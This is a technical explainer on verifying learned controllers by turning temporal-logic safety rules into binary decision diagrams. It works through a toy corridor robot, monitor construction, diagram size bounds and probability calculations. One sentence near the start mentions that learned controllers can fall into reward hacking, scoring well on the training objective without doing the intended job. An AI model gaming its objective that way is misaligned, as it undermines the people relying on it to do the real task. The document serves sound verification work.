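# Compiling temporal safety specifications into decision diagrams to check learned controllers

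## What does checking a learned controller involve?

A controller, which research papers mostly call a policy, is a rule that picks an action based on a system's current state or its history so far. Examples include the rules that steer a warehouse robot or choose a game program's next move. A controller is learned if training produced it, whether by rewarding a neural network over many trials or by fitting one to recordings of an expert. Checking it means calculating whether the finished controller meets a precisely written requirement, rather than just watching it run for a while.

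Training alone gives no such assurance. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) write in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that learned robot controllers are hard to interpret, cope badly with situations unlike their training data, and can fall into reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training objective without doing the intended job. Test runs catch some of these problems, but they don't show what happens in runs that nobody tried.

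Formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with proving properties of programs and machines, offer several approaches that differ in strength. Verification seeks a proof that covers every possible run of a model. Falsification searches for a single bad run, which is easier, but as Manganaris and colleagues point out, failing to find one does not prove that none exists. Run-time monitoring tracks the controller as it operates, so that a person can step in when something goes wrong. Synthesis builds a new controller from the requirement without using the existing one.

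One way to do the calculation is to write the requirement as a yes-or-no function of everything the controller and the environment do, and store that function as a compact graph called a binary decision diagram. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) introduced this method to infer which task a demonstrator was attempting, from demonstrations that might include failures. The graph does not depend on that purpose, so someone who already knows the task can use it to check a controller.

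### The requirement, the dynamics and the controller

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the usual form of a formal check, which takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and returns yes or no. If the answer is no, the check usually also returns a counterexample, which is a concrete execution in which the property fails. When the system is a controller, the property is the specification, and the environment model describes the dynamics, meaning which states can follow a given action in a given state, and perhaps with what probability.

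None of the three is easy to obtain for a learned controller. Verification has traditionally succeeded on circuits and C programs, where engineers knew exactly what the system was. A deep neural network with thousands of parameters is hard to model even after training has stopped, and if training continues, the verdict applies only to the version checked. The dynamics can be even harder to model. For a car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the variables that matter, and a model that errs on the side of allowing too much behavior will produce an overwhelming number of false alarms. A proof therefore covers the controller only within a model, and it applies on the street only to the extent that the model does.

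This report uses one invented example throughout. A robot is in a corridor with three cells, 0, 1 and 2. It starts in cell 1, and cell 0 is the hazard. At each step the controller picks an action bit a. If a=0, the robot stays where it is, and if a=1, it moves one cell to the right, stopping at cell 2. Then the environment flips a fair coin c, and if c=1, a gust pushes the robot one cell to the left. The rule is "never in cell 0 during two steps".

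| Cell before the step | Action | Cell after, if c=0 | Cell after, if c=1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay (a=0) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | right (a=1) | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | stay (a=0) | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | right (a=1) | 2 | 1 |

What the robot does after it has reached cell 0 makes no difference, because by then it has broken the rule.

A run, also called a trace, path or trajectory, is one finite sequence of actions and environment outcomes from a start state. The horizon is the fixed number of steps over which the rule applies to a run, here two. Each step has one action bit and one coin, so the robot has 2⁴ = 16 possible runs. Four enter the hazard at the first step, when the robot stays and meets a gust, whatever happens at the second step. Two more enter it at the second step, when the robot starts that step in cell 1, stays and meets a gust. The other ten satisfy the rule.

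Those ten runs are the specification. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia define a specification as a set of runs of a fixed length, and a run satisfies it if it is in the set. A sentence is only a convenient way to pick out the set, and the same sentence picks out a different set if the map changes.

Engineers often write rules about time in linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. It adds operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to the usual "and", "or" and "not". The robot's rule is "always not in cell 0", limited to two steps. Other rules depend on the order of events. In one task from Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia's experiments, a robot moves on a grid with water, drying tiles and a recharging point. If it steps in the water, it must dry off before it recharges. Checking this rule requires knowing whether the robot is wet as well as where it is.

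A monitor is a finite-state machine, a device with a fixed list of internal states, that reads a run step by step and reports whether the specification holds. Three states are enough for the water rule (dry, wet, and violated), and two are enough for the corridor (fine so far and violated). *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) gives the standard form for such rules, in which the error state is a trap. No later event can lead out of it, so a run that breaks the rule still counts as a violation whatever happens afterward.

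That trap is characteristic of safety properties. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) defines a safety property of infinite runs as one for which every violating run has a bad prefix, a finite opening stretch after which the run violates the property however it continues. "Never reach a bad state" is the standard example. "Eventually reach the goal" is a co-safety property. Success shows after finitely many steps, but a run that has not yet reached the goal might still do so. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, proves that a monitor can usefully watch either kind, meaning that from any point some finite continuation would force a verdict.

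A fixed horizon removes much of this difference. Whether a run satisfies "recharge before step 20" is settled by step 20, and every other specification that is a set of fixed-length runs is likewise settled by the end of its horizon. However, the check doesn't cover what happens afterwards. For example, if the corridor robot moves right twice and then stays put, it satisfies the two-step rule in every run but lands in the hazard at the third step with probability 1/4. This happens when one gust leaves it in cell 1 at the end of the second step and another pushes it into cell 0.

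### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Asking whether a controller is safe can mean asking whether any run breaks the rule, how probable a violation is, or whether some other controller could satisfy the rule. We can ask all three questions about the corridor controller that always stays.

The short counterexample "stay, gust" shows that a run can break the rule. In *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, Schubert and Höller (2026) look for such runs. They define a controller as unsafe if the actions it selects can lead from an initial state to an unsafe state without first passing through a goal state. The check ignores probabilities and considers everything the environment can do.

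Checking can also measure how probable a violation is. The lazy robot survives only if both coins come up 0, which happens one time in four if the coins are fair, so it breaks the rule with probability 3/4. If gusts came once in a thousand steps, the same controller would break the rule with probability of about 0.002. An engineer might well accept the robot that faces rare gusts and refuse the other, but a yes-or-no check would give the same answer for both, that a violation is possible. Seshia and colleagues complained that most existing verification methods answered only Boolean questions, and asked for quantitative ones.

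In the corridor, a fixed controller's violation probability is zero exactly when it has no violating run. Each pair of coin results has probability 1/4, so even one violating run makes the violation probability at least 1/4. The equivalence holds for any finite number of fair coins, though with many coins the smallest possible nonzero probability becomes tiny.

The synthesis question is whether some other controller could satisfy the rule. *Sciduction* (2012) describes verification as starting with a system, an environment and a property, and synthesis as starting with the property and the environment and looking for a system. In the corridor, a controller that always moves right satisfies the rule, because it is in cell 2 whenever the gust comes and can be pushed back only to cell 1. The lazy robot's failures are therefore the fault of its controller. If no such alternative had existed,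 more training would not have helped, and somebody would have had to change the rule or the robot.

For the third question, finding one run that satisfies the rule proves very little, because the controller chooses the actions but not the coins. Even the lazy robot has such a run, the one in which no gust comes. A controller satisfies the rule only if it does so for every sequence of coins, and each of its actions can depend only on the coins that have already fallen. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia describe this as a game for one and a half players, in which the agent chooses an action and the environment then samples an outcome, turn by turn. A data structure used to answer the third question has to preserve this order of turns.

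### Binary decision diagrams

A Boolean function, such as "(a and b) or c", takes variables that are each true or false and returns true or false. The obvious way to store one is a table with a row for each combination of inputs, which has eight rows for three variables and over a million for twenty. The robot's rule is a Boolean function of four variables: two action bits and two coins.

A decision tree holds the same information as the table. It asks for the value of a, then b, then c, branching each time, and ends in true or false. For three variables it has seven tests and eight end nodes, so nothing is saved yet. A binary decision diagram, or BDD, is what remains of such a tree after two simplifications. The variables must appear in the same order along every path, and then two rules apply for as long as either can change anything. Schubert and Höller call them merge and delete:

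- Merge: if two parts of the graph are identical, keep one and redirect all the arrows to it.
- Delete: if both branches of a test lead to the same place, the test makes no difference, so remove it and send its incoming arrows straight on.

For example, the rules reduce the diagram for "(a and b) or c", with the order a, b, c, to three tests. When a and b are both true, the result is true whatever c is, so the delete rule removes that test of c. The other three tests of c are identical, since each returns the value of c, so they merge into one. When a is false, both branches of the test of b now lead to the remaining test of c, so the delete rule removes that test of b too. The final diagram tests a first. If a is false, it tests c next. If a is true, it tests b, then returns true if b is true and moves to the same test of c otherwise. Applying the rules in a different order gives the same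 diagram.

The, size of a decision diagram can depend on the order of its variables. With the order a, c, b, the same function needs four tests instead of three, because c must be tested separately for each value of a. Bryant (1992), in *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*, gives a more extreme example, a function that is true when both members of at least one of n pairs (a₁ and b₁, a₂ and b₂, and so on) are true. If each a is next to its partner in the order, the diagram has 2n tests. If all the a's come first, the diagram must distinguish every combination of their values before it reaches the b's, and it has 2(2ⁿ − 1) tests. For twenty pairs, that is 40 tests against roughly two million. For some functions, such as the middle bits of a product of two integers, the diagram is exponentially large in every order.

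Once the variable order is fixed, each function has exactly one reduced diagram. A constant function's diagram is a single end node, because the rules would remove anything more. For any other function, let x be the first variable in the order that affects the result. The diagram must begin with x. If it began with an earlier variable, which does not affect the result, both branches would represent the same function of fewer variables. By the same argument applied to smaller functions, the branches would be the same graph, and the delete rule would have removed the test. If the diagram began with a later variable, it would never test x. The two branches from x represent the function when x is false and when x is true. Each is a function of fewer variables and has only one diagram, so the original function also has only one.

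This makes some hard-looking questions trivial once the diagrams are built. Two formulas mean the same thing if and only if their diagrams are identical. A formula is true for every input if and only if its diagram is the single end node "true", and no input satisfies it if and only if its diagram is the single end node "false". Schubert and Höller note that testing whether a finished diagram is satisfiable takes constant time, which means that building the diagram must be at least NP-hard, so no one should expect a method that is fast in every case. However, many functions of practical interest have small BDDs, and programs can build large diagrams by combining small ones, without first writing out the full tree. Bryant reported in 1992 that applications with over a million nodes were routine on the workstations of the time.

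A diagram with shared parts also suits dynamic programming, which means solving each subproblem once and reusing the answer. Suppose a, b and c are fair coins, and we want the probability that "(a and b) or c" is true. We work from the bottom up. The test of c gives 1/2. The test of b leads to c on one side and to true on the other, so its value is the average of 1/2 and 1, which is 3/4. The test of a leads to c on one side and to b on the other, so its value is the average of 1/2 and 3/4, which is 5/8. This matches the table, where five of the eight rows are true. Two arrows lead to the test of c, but we compute its value only once, so the calculation takes three steps instead of the seven needed for the full tree.

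The corridor has the same kind of shared subproblems. The robot can stay and meet no gust, or move right and be blown back. Either way, it has kept to the rule, is in cell 1, and has one step left. The same things can happen next in both cases, so there is no need to work them out twice.

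## How does a temporal specification become a decision diagram?

The corridor rule is a Boolean function of four bits, but nobody writes requirements in that form. An engineer writes a sentence about time, such as "never in cell 0" or "after stepping in water, dry off before recharging", and describes separately how the robot moves. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia combine the two in four steps:

1. Turn the sentence into a monitor.
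2. Connect the monitor to the transition function, which gives the next state for each state, action and set of coin flips.
3. Copy the combination once for each step up to the horizon, so that the verdict depends only on the action bits and coin bits of the run.
4. Store the resulting function as a BDD. This is a run diagram, since each path through it stands for one or more whole runs.

The method takes for granted that a few fair coins per step can reproduce the environment's randomness, exactly or nearly so.

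### From a sentence to a monitor

The first step is easiest in past-time temporal logic, whose operators look back from the present. "Historically p" means that p has held at every step so far. "p since q" means that q held at some step and p has held at every step after it. Each operator's current value depends only on what is true now and on the operator's value one step earlier, so a monitor needs to store only one bit per operator. For example, "p since q" holds now if q holds now, or if p holds now and "p since q" held one step earlier. *Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, 2022) draws the monitor for "historically x" as a circuit with one AND gate and one memory bit that starts at 1.

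The water rule needs two such bits. The robot is wet if "not on a drying tile, since water" holds, and the rule is "historically, if the robot is recharging, it is not wet". Two bits have four combinations, but the monitor has only three states (dry, wet and violated) because wetness no longer matters after a violation. In general, a formula with n past-time operators gives a monitor with at most 2ⁿ states.

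Many engineers prefer operators that look forward. Linear temporal logic on finite runs, or LTLf, applies the operators of ordinary linear temporal logic to runs that end. In *Engineering an LTLf Synthesis Tool*, Duret-Lutz, Zhu and colleagues (2025) build a monitor for an LTLf formula by rewriting it after every step into what the rest of the run must satisfy. They also keep a flag for whether the run could acceptably stop there. "Always p" stays the same if p holds at the current step and becomes "false" if p fails. "Eventually p" becomes "true" once p holds. Until then it stays the same, and the flag is off because stopping would violate the formula.

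In this logic, the water rule is "always, if the robot is on water, it does not recharge up to and including the next drying tile". An ordinary tile leaves the formula unchanged. A water tile adds the obligation not to recharge up to and including the next drying tile, and that drying tile removes it. If the robot recharges while the obligation is in force, the formula becomes "false". The only possible formulas are the original, the original with the obligation, and "false", which are the monitor's three states.

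Every specification over a fixed horizon has a monitor, since a machine could store the entire run so far. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia mention this worst case, in which the monitor is the full decision tree and offers no benefit.

### Joining the monitor to the dynamics

Two bits can describe the corridor robot and its monitor together. Let r be true when the robot is in cell 2, and let v be true once it has broken the rule. If both are false, the robot is in cell 1. After an action a and a coin c, the new values are:

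- r′ = (r or a) and not c
- v′ = v or (not r and not a and c)

In words, the robot ends the step in cell 2 if no gust came and it was already there or moved there. It breaks the rule if it is in cell 1, stays, and meets a gust. After a violation, v stays true and r no longer matters.

Memory bits with a fixed function that updates them form a sequential circuit. To cover two steps, we write the function twice and feed the results of the first copy into the second. Hardware engineers do the same in bounded model checking, which looks for errors within a set number of steps. The robot starts with r and v both false, so after one step:

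- r₁ = a₁ and not c₁
- v₁ = not a₁ and c₁

After two steps, v₂ = v₁ or (not r₁ and not a₂ and c₂). Substituting the first step's results gives

v₂ = (not a₁ and c₁) or (not (a₁ and not c₁) and not a₂ and c₂).

The formula no longer contains the state, only two action bits and two coin bits. A run satisfies the rule exactly when v₂ is false.

With a longer horizon, the written formula could become very large, because each mention of r or v adds another copy of the earlier steps. A BDD program avoids this by substituting one diagram into another and reducing the result each time. For the corridor, it can work backward from the end. The final verdict, "not v", is a diagram with one test. Replacing v with its update gives "not v and (r or a₂ or not c₂)", which has four tests. Replacing v and r with their values after the first step gives the finished diagram, which has five. The program never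 builds the full tree, which has 15 tests.

### Fifteen tests become five

The full tree in the order a₁, c₁, a₂, c₂ has one test of a₁, two of c₁, four of a₂ and eight of c₂. The reduction is easiest to follow from the bottom.

Six of the eight tests of c₂ make no difference, because either the robot has already broken the rule or it cannot reach cell 0 in this step even if a gust comes. The delete rule removes these six. The other two tests, from runs in which the robot is in cell 1 and stays, are identical, so the merge rule leaves one.

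Of the four tests of a₂, one follows a violation, so both its branches end in false. Another follows a move to cell 2 with no gust, so both its branches end in true. The delete rule also removes both of these tests. The remaining two follow "stay, no gust" and "right, gust". Both histories leave the robot in cell 1 with one step to go, so their subgraphs are identical and merge. The two tests of c₁ have different branches, so both remain.

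| Node | Bit it tests | If the bit is 0 | If the bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁ | node 2 | node 3 |
| 2 | c₁ | node 4 | false |
| 3 | c₁ | true | node 4 |
| 4 | a₂ | node 5 | true |
| 5 | c₂ | true | false |

Nobody had to tell the program that two histories led to the same cell. It found two identical subgraphs and kept one.

The diagram saves more tests as the horizon grows. In this corridor, each extra step adds three tests to the diagram, one of the action (for a robot in cell 1) and two of the coin. A robot in cell 2 needs no action test because only the coin determines whether it ends the step in cell 1 or cell 2. A ten-step diagram has 29 tests, while the full tree has 1,048,575.

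These small numbers depend on the order of the variables. If both actions came before both coins, the two-step diagram would have seven tests instead of five, and the ten-step diagram would have at least 2,046. Any two different sequences of ten actions have different results for some sequence of gusts, so after the action tests, the diagram would need a separate place for each of the 1,024 action sequences.

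Vazquez-Chanlatte calls an order causal if it follows the way information reaches the controller. Earlier steps come before later ones, and within a step the controller's action bits come before the coin bits. If an opponent chooses its moves instead of drawing them at random, its bits go between the two. A causal order also keeps the game's turns in sequence, which matters when checking whether another controller could do better.

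### Bit patterns that mean nothing

The corridor robot has two actions, which fit exactly into one bit. If it could also move left, it would need two bits to encode its three actions. Two bits have four patterns, so one pattern would stand for no action.

For that pattern, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia add a third end node alongside true and false. It marks a path as invalid, and later calculations ignore the edges that lead to it. If the path ended in true, a search for the best controller might choose an action that doesn't exist, and if it ended in false, a search for the worst case might report a failure in which the robot takes that action. The third node can also rule out an action in some states only, such as moving right at the right-hand edge of a map.

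A multi-terminal BDD (MTBDD), also called an algebraic decision diagram, is a decision diagram whose end nodes can hold values other than true and false. The same merge and delete rules apply, and each function still has only one reduced diagram for a given variable order.

### How large can the diagram become?

Corollary 1 of Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia's paper gives an upper limit on the size of a run diagram in causal order:

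size ≤ τ · (log₂|A| + q) · 2^q · |A| · |S| · |M|

Here τ is the horizon, |A| the number of actions, q the number of coins per step, |S| the number of states and |M| the number of monitor states. The product of the first two factors is the number of bits in a run, and the rest limits how many nodes can test any one bit.

In the proof, the calculation is a row of boxes, one for each bit in the order of the diagram. Each box reads its own bit and a message from the box on its left, then passes a message to the right. If two openings of a run produce the same message at some point, the same later bits give the same verdict for both, so the verdict is the same Boolean function of the remaining bits. A reduced diagram stores each function once, so the two openings lead to the same node. The number of nodes that test a given bit therefore cannot exceed the number of possible messages.

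For a robot, the message needs only the current state, the monitor's state, and any bits of the current action and coin flips that the boxes have already read. There are at most 2^q · |A| · |S| · |M| such messages. Nothing has to pass to the left, because the robot's current position does not depend on later gusts. This is crucial, because even a few bits passed to the left would make the limit for each box useless. When messages pass in both directions, the general theorem gives a limit of 2^(a · 2^b) for each box, where a and b are the numbers of bits passed to the right and to the left.

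The corridor has a horizon of two, two actions, one coin per step, three cells and two monitor states, so the limit is 2 · (1 + 1) · 2 · 2 · 3 · 2 = 96. The actual diagram has five tests. The limit allows 24 nodes for every bit, including nodes for situations that never arise, such as a robot in cell 0 with its monitor in the no-violation state. It also doesn't account for deleting tests that make no difference. For the specification that accepts every run, the diagram is a single end node at any horizon, but the limit grows with the horizon.

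The limit is larger than a table with an entry for every combination of time step, state, action and monitor state, which would have 2 · 3 · 2 · 2 = 24 entries for the corridor. The corollary guarantees that the diagram won't grow exponentially with the horizon, but it does not prove that the diagram is smaller than the table. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia acknowledge that the result is unsurprising in hindsight, and expect the practical advantage to come from skipped steps and symmetries that the reduction finds automatically.

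The causal diagram grows linearly with the horizon only if the monitor does not grow with it. The rule "in the second half of the run, repeat the actions of the first half" breaks this condition. With two possible actions at each step and twenty steps, a monitor must store ten action bits, which have 1,024 combinations, and every two further steps double that number. The causal diagram grows at the same rate. Bryant's example of paired variables has the same problem when the first members of all the pairs come before their partners.

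The number of states can also be a problem, because the corollary's limit is proportional to it. A robot described by 30 yes-or-no features has over a billion possible states.

### Building the diagram can cost more than storing it

The corollary bounds the size of the finished diagram but not the work needed to build it. Combining two diagrams of a and b nodes with "and" or "or" gives a diagram of at most a · b nodes. Substituting diagrams g₁ to gₙ into a diagram f takes time at most proportional to n · |f|² · |g|, where |f| is the size of f and |g| is the size of the largest gᵢ. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia conclude that repeated substitution takes time polynomial in the horizon and in the numbers of actions, states and monitor states.

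Vazquez-Chanlatte warns that construction can take exponential time even when the formula is short. This can happen because a short formula can describe exponentially many states. Building a diagram is NP-hard, so a better algorithm is unlikely to remove the difficulty altogether. Most Boolean functions don't have small diagrams, because there are far more functions than small diagrams. The method therefore depends on real rules and dynamics being much more regular than a random function.

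Unnecessary states in the monitor do not change the finished diagram. For a given variable order, the diagram depends only on which runs satisfy the rule, so the four-state monitor for the water rule produces the same diagram as the three-state one.

### What happened on a grid

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia tried the method on a robot that could move in four directions on an 8 × 8 grid, with a horizon of ten steps. With probability 1/32, the robot slipped and moved left instead of in the chosen direction. They wrote three rules (avoid lava, eventually recharge, and don't recharge while wet) and built diagrams for each rule, every combination of the rules, and the specification that accepts everything.

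| Specification | Nodes | Build time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every run | 1 | 0.48 |
| Avoid lava | 1,797 | 1.5 |
| Eventually recharge | 1,628 | 1.2 |
| Don't recharge while wet | 850 | 1.6 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 523 | 1.9 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | 1,913 | 1.5 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 1,842 | 2 |
| All three rules | 577 | 1.6 |

Adding a rule can make the diagram smaller. The diagrams for "avoid lava" and "eventually recharge" have 1,797 and 1,628 nodes. Their combination could in principle have almost three million, but it has only 523. A likely reason is that many runs reach a point where they can no longer satisfy both rules, after which the remaining tests make no difference.

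Build time is only weakly related to diagram size. The 523-node diagram took longer to build than the 1,913-node one, and even the single-node diagram took almost half a second, so fixed overheads probably account for much of the time.

For comparison, the authors calculated the size of an explicit table of time steps, states, actions and monitor states, which has 10 · 64 · 4 = 2,560 entries for each monitor state. "Avoid lava" needs two monitor states, so its table would have 5,120 entries, nearly three times the number of nodes in its diagram. The water rule needs three, so its table would have 7,680 entries, compared with 850 nodes. These savings are useful but not spectacular, and a node is not equivalent to a table entry. The authors call the table a straw man. A more careful program would leave out states that the robot can't reach and stop tracking the robot after a violation, which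 would narrow the gap.

The corollary's limit is too loose to help much here. A slip probability of 1/32 takes five fair coins, so the limit is 573,440 nodes per monitor state, hundreds of times the actual sizes.

All these figures come from one toy domain. The paper gives no diagram sizes for a second map, a longer horizon or a different slip probability, so only the proof supports its claim that size grows linearly with the horizon. The experiment also doesn't show how large a problem the method can handle before it runs out of memory.

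### Automata stored as decision diagrams

Other research also turns temporal formulas into decision diagrams, but the diagrams store a monitor instead of a set of runs. The aim is usually to synthesize a controller that satisfies an LTLf formula whatever the environment does. The tools translate the formula into a machine like the monitors above, usually called a deterministic finite automaton, then treat the automaton as a game between the controller and the environment.

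Duret-Lutz and colleagues describe two obstacles to the translation. The first is the number of inputs. If a formula mentions 20 yes-or-no facts about the world, a monitor can receive over a million different inputs at each step, and a plain table always needs an entry for each of them in every state. The second is the number of states, which in the worst case is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Their own construction guarantees at most 2 to the power 2ˢ states for a formula with s subformulas. The water rule has seven subformulas, so the bound is 2¹²⁸ states, although its monitor has three.

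Multi-terminal BDDs avoid the need to list every combination of inputs. *ltlf2dfa*, a translation program from the open-source automata library Spot, stores one diagram for each state of the automaton. Each diagram tests which facts are true at the current step, and its end nodes contain the next states. For the water rule, the diagram for "dry" tests only whether the tile is water, and leads to "wet" or "dry". The diagram for "wet" first tests whether the robot is recharging, which leads to "violated". If the robot isn't recharging, the diagram tests whether the tile is a drying tile. Since a tile has only one type, these three tests replace a table with 24 entries. Diagrams for different states can also share nodes.

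Even with decision diagrams, the automaton can reach the worst-case number of states, but this is far from typical. Favorito (2022), in *Automata-Theoretic Techniques for Reasoning and Learning in Linear-Time Temporal Logics*, notes that the translation works much better for finite runs than for infinite ones. The construction also depends on the logic. A prototype in *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (2025) builds the automaton for a past-time formula directly as decision diagrams, but for an LTLf formula it first lists the states explicitly and then converts the result.

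Much of the progress in these tools has come from avoiding unnecessary states. Syft, the first LTLf synthesizer, built the complete automaton before solving the game, and its experiments showed that this construction was the main bottleneck. Later programs such as Lisa and Lydia split the formula into parts and simplified each part's automaton before combining them. Spot's current synthesizer, *ltlfsynt*, builds the automaton and solves the game at the same time, so it can stop as soon as the winner is determined. In *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability*, Alon, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report that *ltlfsynt* ranked first among LTLf tools in the 2025 reactive synthesis competition. They extend it to controllers that observe only part of their environment and report large gains over earlier programs, although several of them also worked on *ltlfsynt* itself.

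Variable order matters in these programs for the same reason as in a run diagram. *ltlfsynt* places the environment's bits before the controller's, which suits a controller that sees the environment's current move before it acts. The corridor robot must choose before the gust, so its action bit belongs first. Some requirements can be satisfied only in one of these settings. For instance, a controller can copy the environment's current signal only if it sees that signal before it acts.

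*Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) used Spot to translate formulas from 1,145 competition problems, with a time limit of 300 seconds. In 30 cases, fewer than 3 percent, time ran out while Spot was still building an automaton. The paper selected problems whose formulas split into separate requirements and translated each requirement individually, so the result is weaker evidence about long formulas that don't split. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (2026) extends the approach beyond finite runs by storing automata for infinite runs in the same kind of diagram.

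For someone who already has a controller, these tools are mainly useful for producing monitors. An automaton from *ltlf2dfa* contains no map, probabilities or horizon. To obtain a run diagram, an engineer can connect the automaton to the robot's transition function and unroll the two together, as with the corridor. The run diagram need not be huge even if the automaton is, because the map and the horizon may rule out most of the automaton's states. But a program benefits from this only if it avoids constructing those states.

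## What can dynamic programming compute on the diagram?

A run diagram stores which runs satisfy the rule. To get probabilities from it, a program works upward from the end nodes to the root, as in the earlier calculation for "(a and b) or c". It gives "true" the value 1 and "false" the value 0, then calculates the value of each test from the values of its two branches. At a coin bit, it takes the average, because the coin is fair. At an action bit, it takes the larger value to model a controller that always chooses well, the smaller value for one that always chooses badly, or the average for one that picks at random.

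The table shows all three calculations for the corridor robot, starting at the bottom of its five-test diagram.

| Node | Bit it tests | Random actions (average) | Best controller (maximum) | Worst controller (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | c₂, after staying in cell 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | a₂, in cell 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | c₁, after moving right | 7/8 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 2 | c₁, after staying | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
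| 1 | a₁ | 5/8 | 1 | 1/4 |

In the column for the best controller, node 5 has value 1/2, because the robot has stayed in cell 1 and only the gust matters. At node 4 the robot can stay, which is worth 1/2, or move right, which is worth 1, so the value is 1. Node 2 averages that 1 with the 0 for an immediate violation, which gives 1/2. Node 3 averages two values of 1, which gives 1. At the root the robot chooses between node 2 and node 3, so the answer is 1.

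The average column gives 0.625, the share of satisfying runs (10 out of 16). The minimum column gives 0.25, the lazy robot's probability of surviving two gusts.

The maximum pass also produces a controller by recording which branch had the larger value at each action bit. Here it records "move right" both times. Where the diagram skips an action bit, the controller can take either action. It needs no separate memory because it only has to follow the diagram during the run.

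The amount of computation is proportional to the number of nodes in the diagram. For ten steps, 29 tests are enough to find that about 17.5 percent of the 1,048,576 runs satisfy the corridor rule, that the best controller always satisfies it, and that the worst satisfies it with probability 1/1,024.

### Changing the operation at the coins

Replacing the average at the coin bits with the minimum treats the wind as an opponent that sees everything the robot has done and picks the worse outcome each time. All values are then 0 or 1, so the pass gives yes-or-no answers.

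| At action bits | At coin bits | Question | Corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Maximum | Does any run satisfy the rule? | 1 (yes) |
| Minimum | Minimum | Does every run satisfy the rule? | 0 (no) |
| Maximum | Minimum | Can some controller satisfy it whatever the wind does? | 1 (yes) |

Vazquez-Chanlatte's thesis allows for an opponent as well as chance, so a diagram can have nodes that take the maximum for the controller, the minimum for the opponent and the average for coin flips.

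Encoding an action in several bits usually causes no trouble. The maximum of four values can be found by taking the maximum of each pair and then the larger of the two results, and the average over four equally likely coin patterns can be computed in pairs the same way. Random actions are an exception when some bit patterns are invalid. If three actions are encoded in two bits and the program ignores the edge to the invalid fourth pattern, the action that is alone on its side of the first bit gets probability 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. To make the probabilities equal, the program has to weight each branch by the number of valid actions below it.

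The average, 0.625, can be a poor estimate of the score of a controller nobody has examined. In their work on *noDice*, a programming language that combines random choices with free ones, Gürtler and Kaminski (2026) warn that replacing a free choice with a fair coin gives no bound on the error, and that the result can be arbitrarily low. For example, if the rule is "choose action 1 at each of ten steps", the best controller satisfies it with certainty, while random actions satisfy it with probability 1 in 1,024.

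### Why the order must follow time

For a single step with one action bit and one coin bit, the value of the rule "the action equals the coin" depends on which bit the diagram tests first. If it tests the action first, either action matches the coin half the time, so the value is 0.5. If it tests the coin first, the controller chooses after seeing the coin and matches it every time, so the value is 1.

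The two diagrams have the same shape, contain three tests each, and represent the same Boolean function. However, only the first describes a robot that must act before the gust. In the second, the robot knows what the gust will be before it acts.

If the pass combines alternatives with the same operation at every variable, the variable order can change the size of the diagram but not the answer. For "the action equals the coin", averaging at both bits gives 1/2 in either order. *Algebraic Model Counting* (Kimmig, Van den Broeck and De Raedt, 2012) showed that the same bottom-up pass can test satisfiability, count satisfying assignments, sum their probabilities or find the probability of the most likely one, depending on which operation combines alternatives and which combines the weights within an alternative.

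Maximum and average can't be swapped in this way, because the average of the best responses is at least as large as the best average response, and often larger. Testing a coin too early can therefore make the best controller look better than it is, and testing it too late can make it look worse. For example, if the rule is "the second action equals the first coin", a controller that sees the first coin before choosing its second action can always satisfy it. A diagram with both actions before both coins gives only 0.5, because it describes a controller that fixes its whole plan in advance.

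Some problems, such as choosing where to place sensors, do require decisions before any outcome is known, but even then this order can slow computation. *Scaling Optimization Over Uncertainty via Compilation* (2025) compared methods on decision problems built from Bayesian networks and found that forcing all the choices to the front of the variable order made the computation time out.

Alternating choices and chance also makes the problem harder in theory. Papadimitriou studied such problems in 1985 as "games against nature". *Dependency Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability* (2019) defines their value one variable at a time, from the outermost inward, taking a maximum at each choice. Deciding whether that value reaches a given threshold is PSPACE-complete. Most computer scientists believe this is harder than finding one satisfying run, which is NP-complete. The pass over a causal diagram takes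 little computation because any hard work was done when building the diagram in that variable order.

A causal ordering lets each action depend on everything that came before it, so the pass also assumes that the controller can observe what it needs. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia assume that the state is fully observed. This is enough for the best controller, because histories that end in the same robot and monitor states share a node. If the robot's sensors can't tell two cells apart, the controller may not be able to achieve the maximum.

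### Unknown odds and discarded runs

For a biased coin, the pass takes a weighted average instead of a plain one. If a gust comes with probability p and the robot acts at random, the same five tests give 1 − 3p/4, which is 0.625 again when p = 1/2.

Often p is not known exactly. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) leaves the weights of such coins open when building the diagram and fills them in afterward. The satisfaction probability is linear in each unknown weight, so its smallest and largest values occur when every weight is at one end of its range. If gusts have a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, the randomly acting robot satisfies the rule with a probability between 0.55 and 0.70. In one of the paper's examples, a robot needs two successful moves, each with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, so it reaches its goal with a probability between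 0.36 and 0.81.

With k unknown coins there are 2ᵏ combinations of extremes, and each needs its own pass over the same diagram. Liell-Cock and Staton offer two shortcuts. The first computes a derivative with each value and uses gradient descent to search for the worst weights. The second computes intervals in a single pass, and the resulting interval always contains the right answer but may be too wide.

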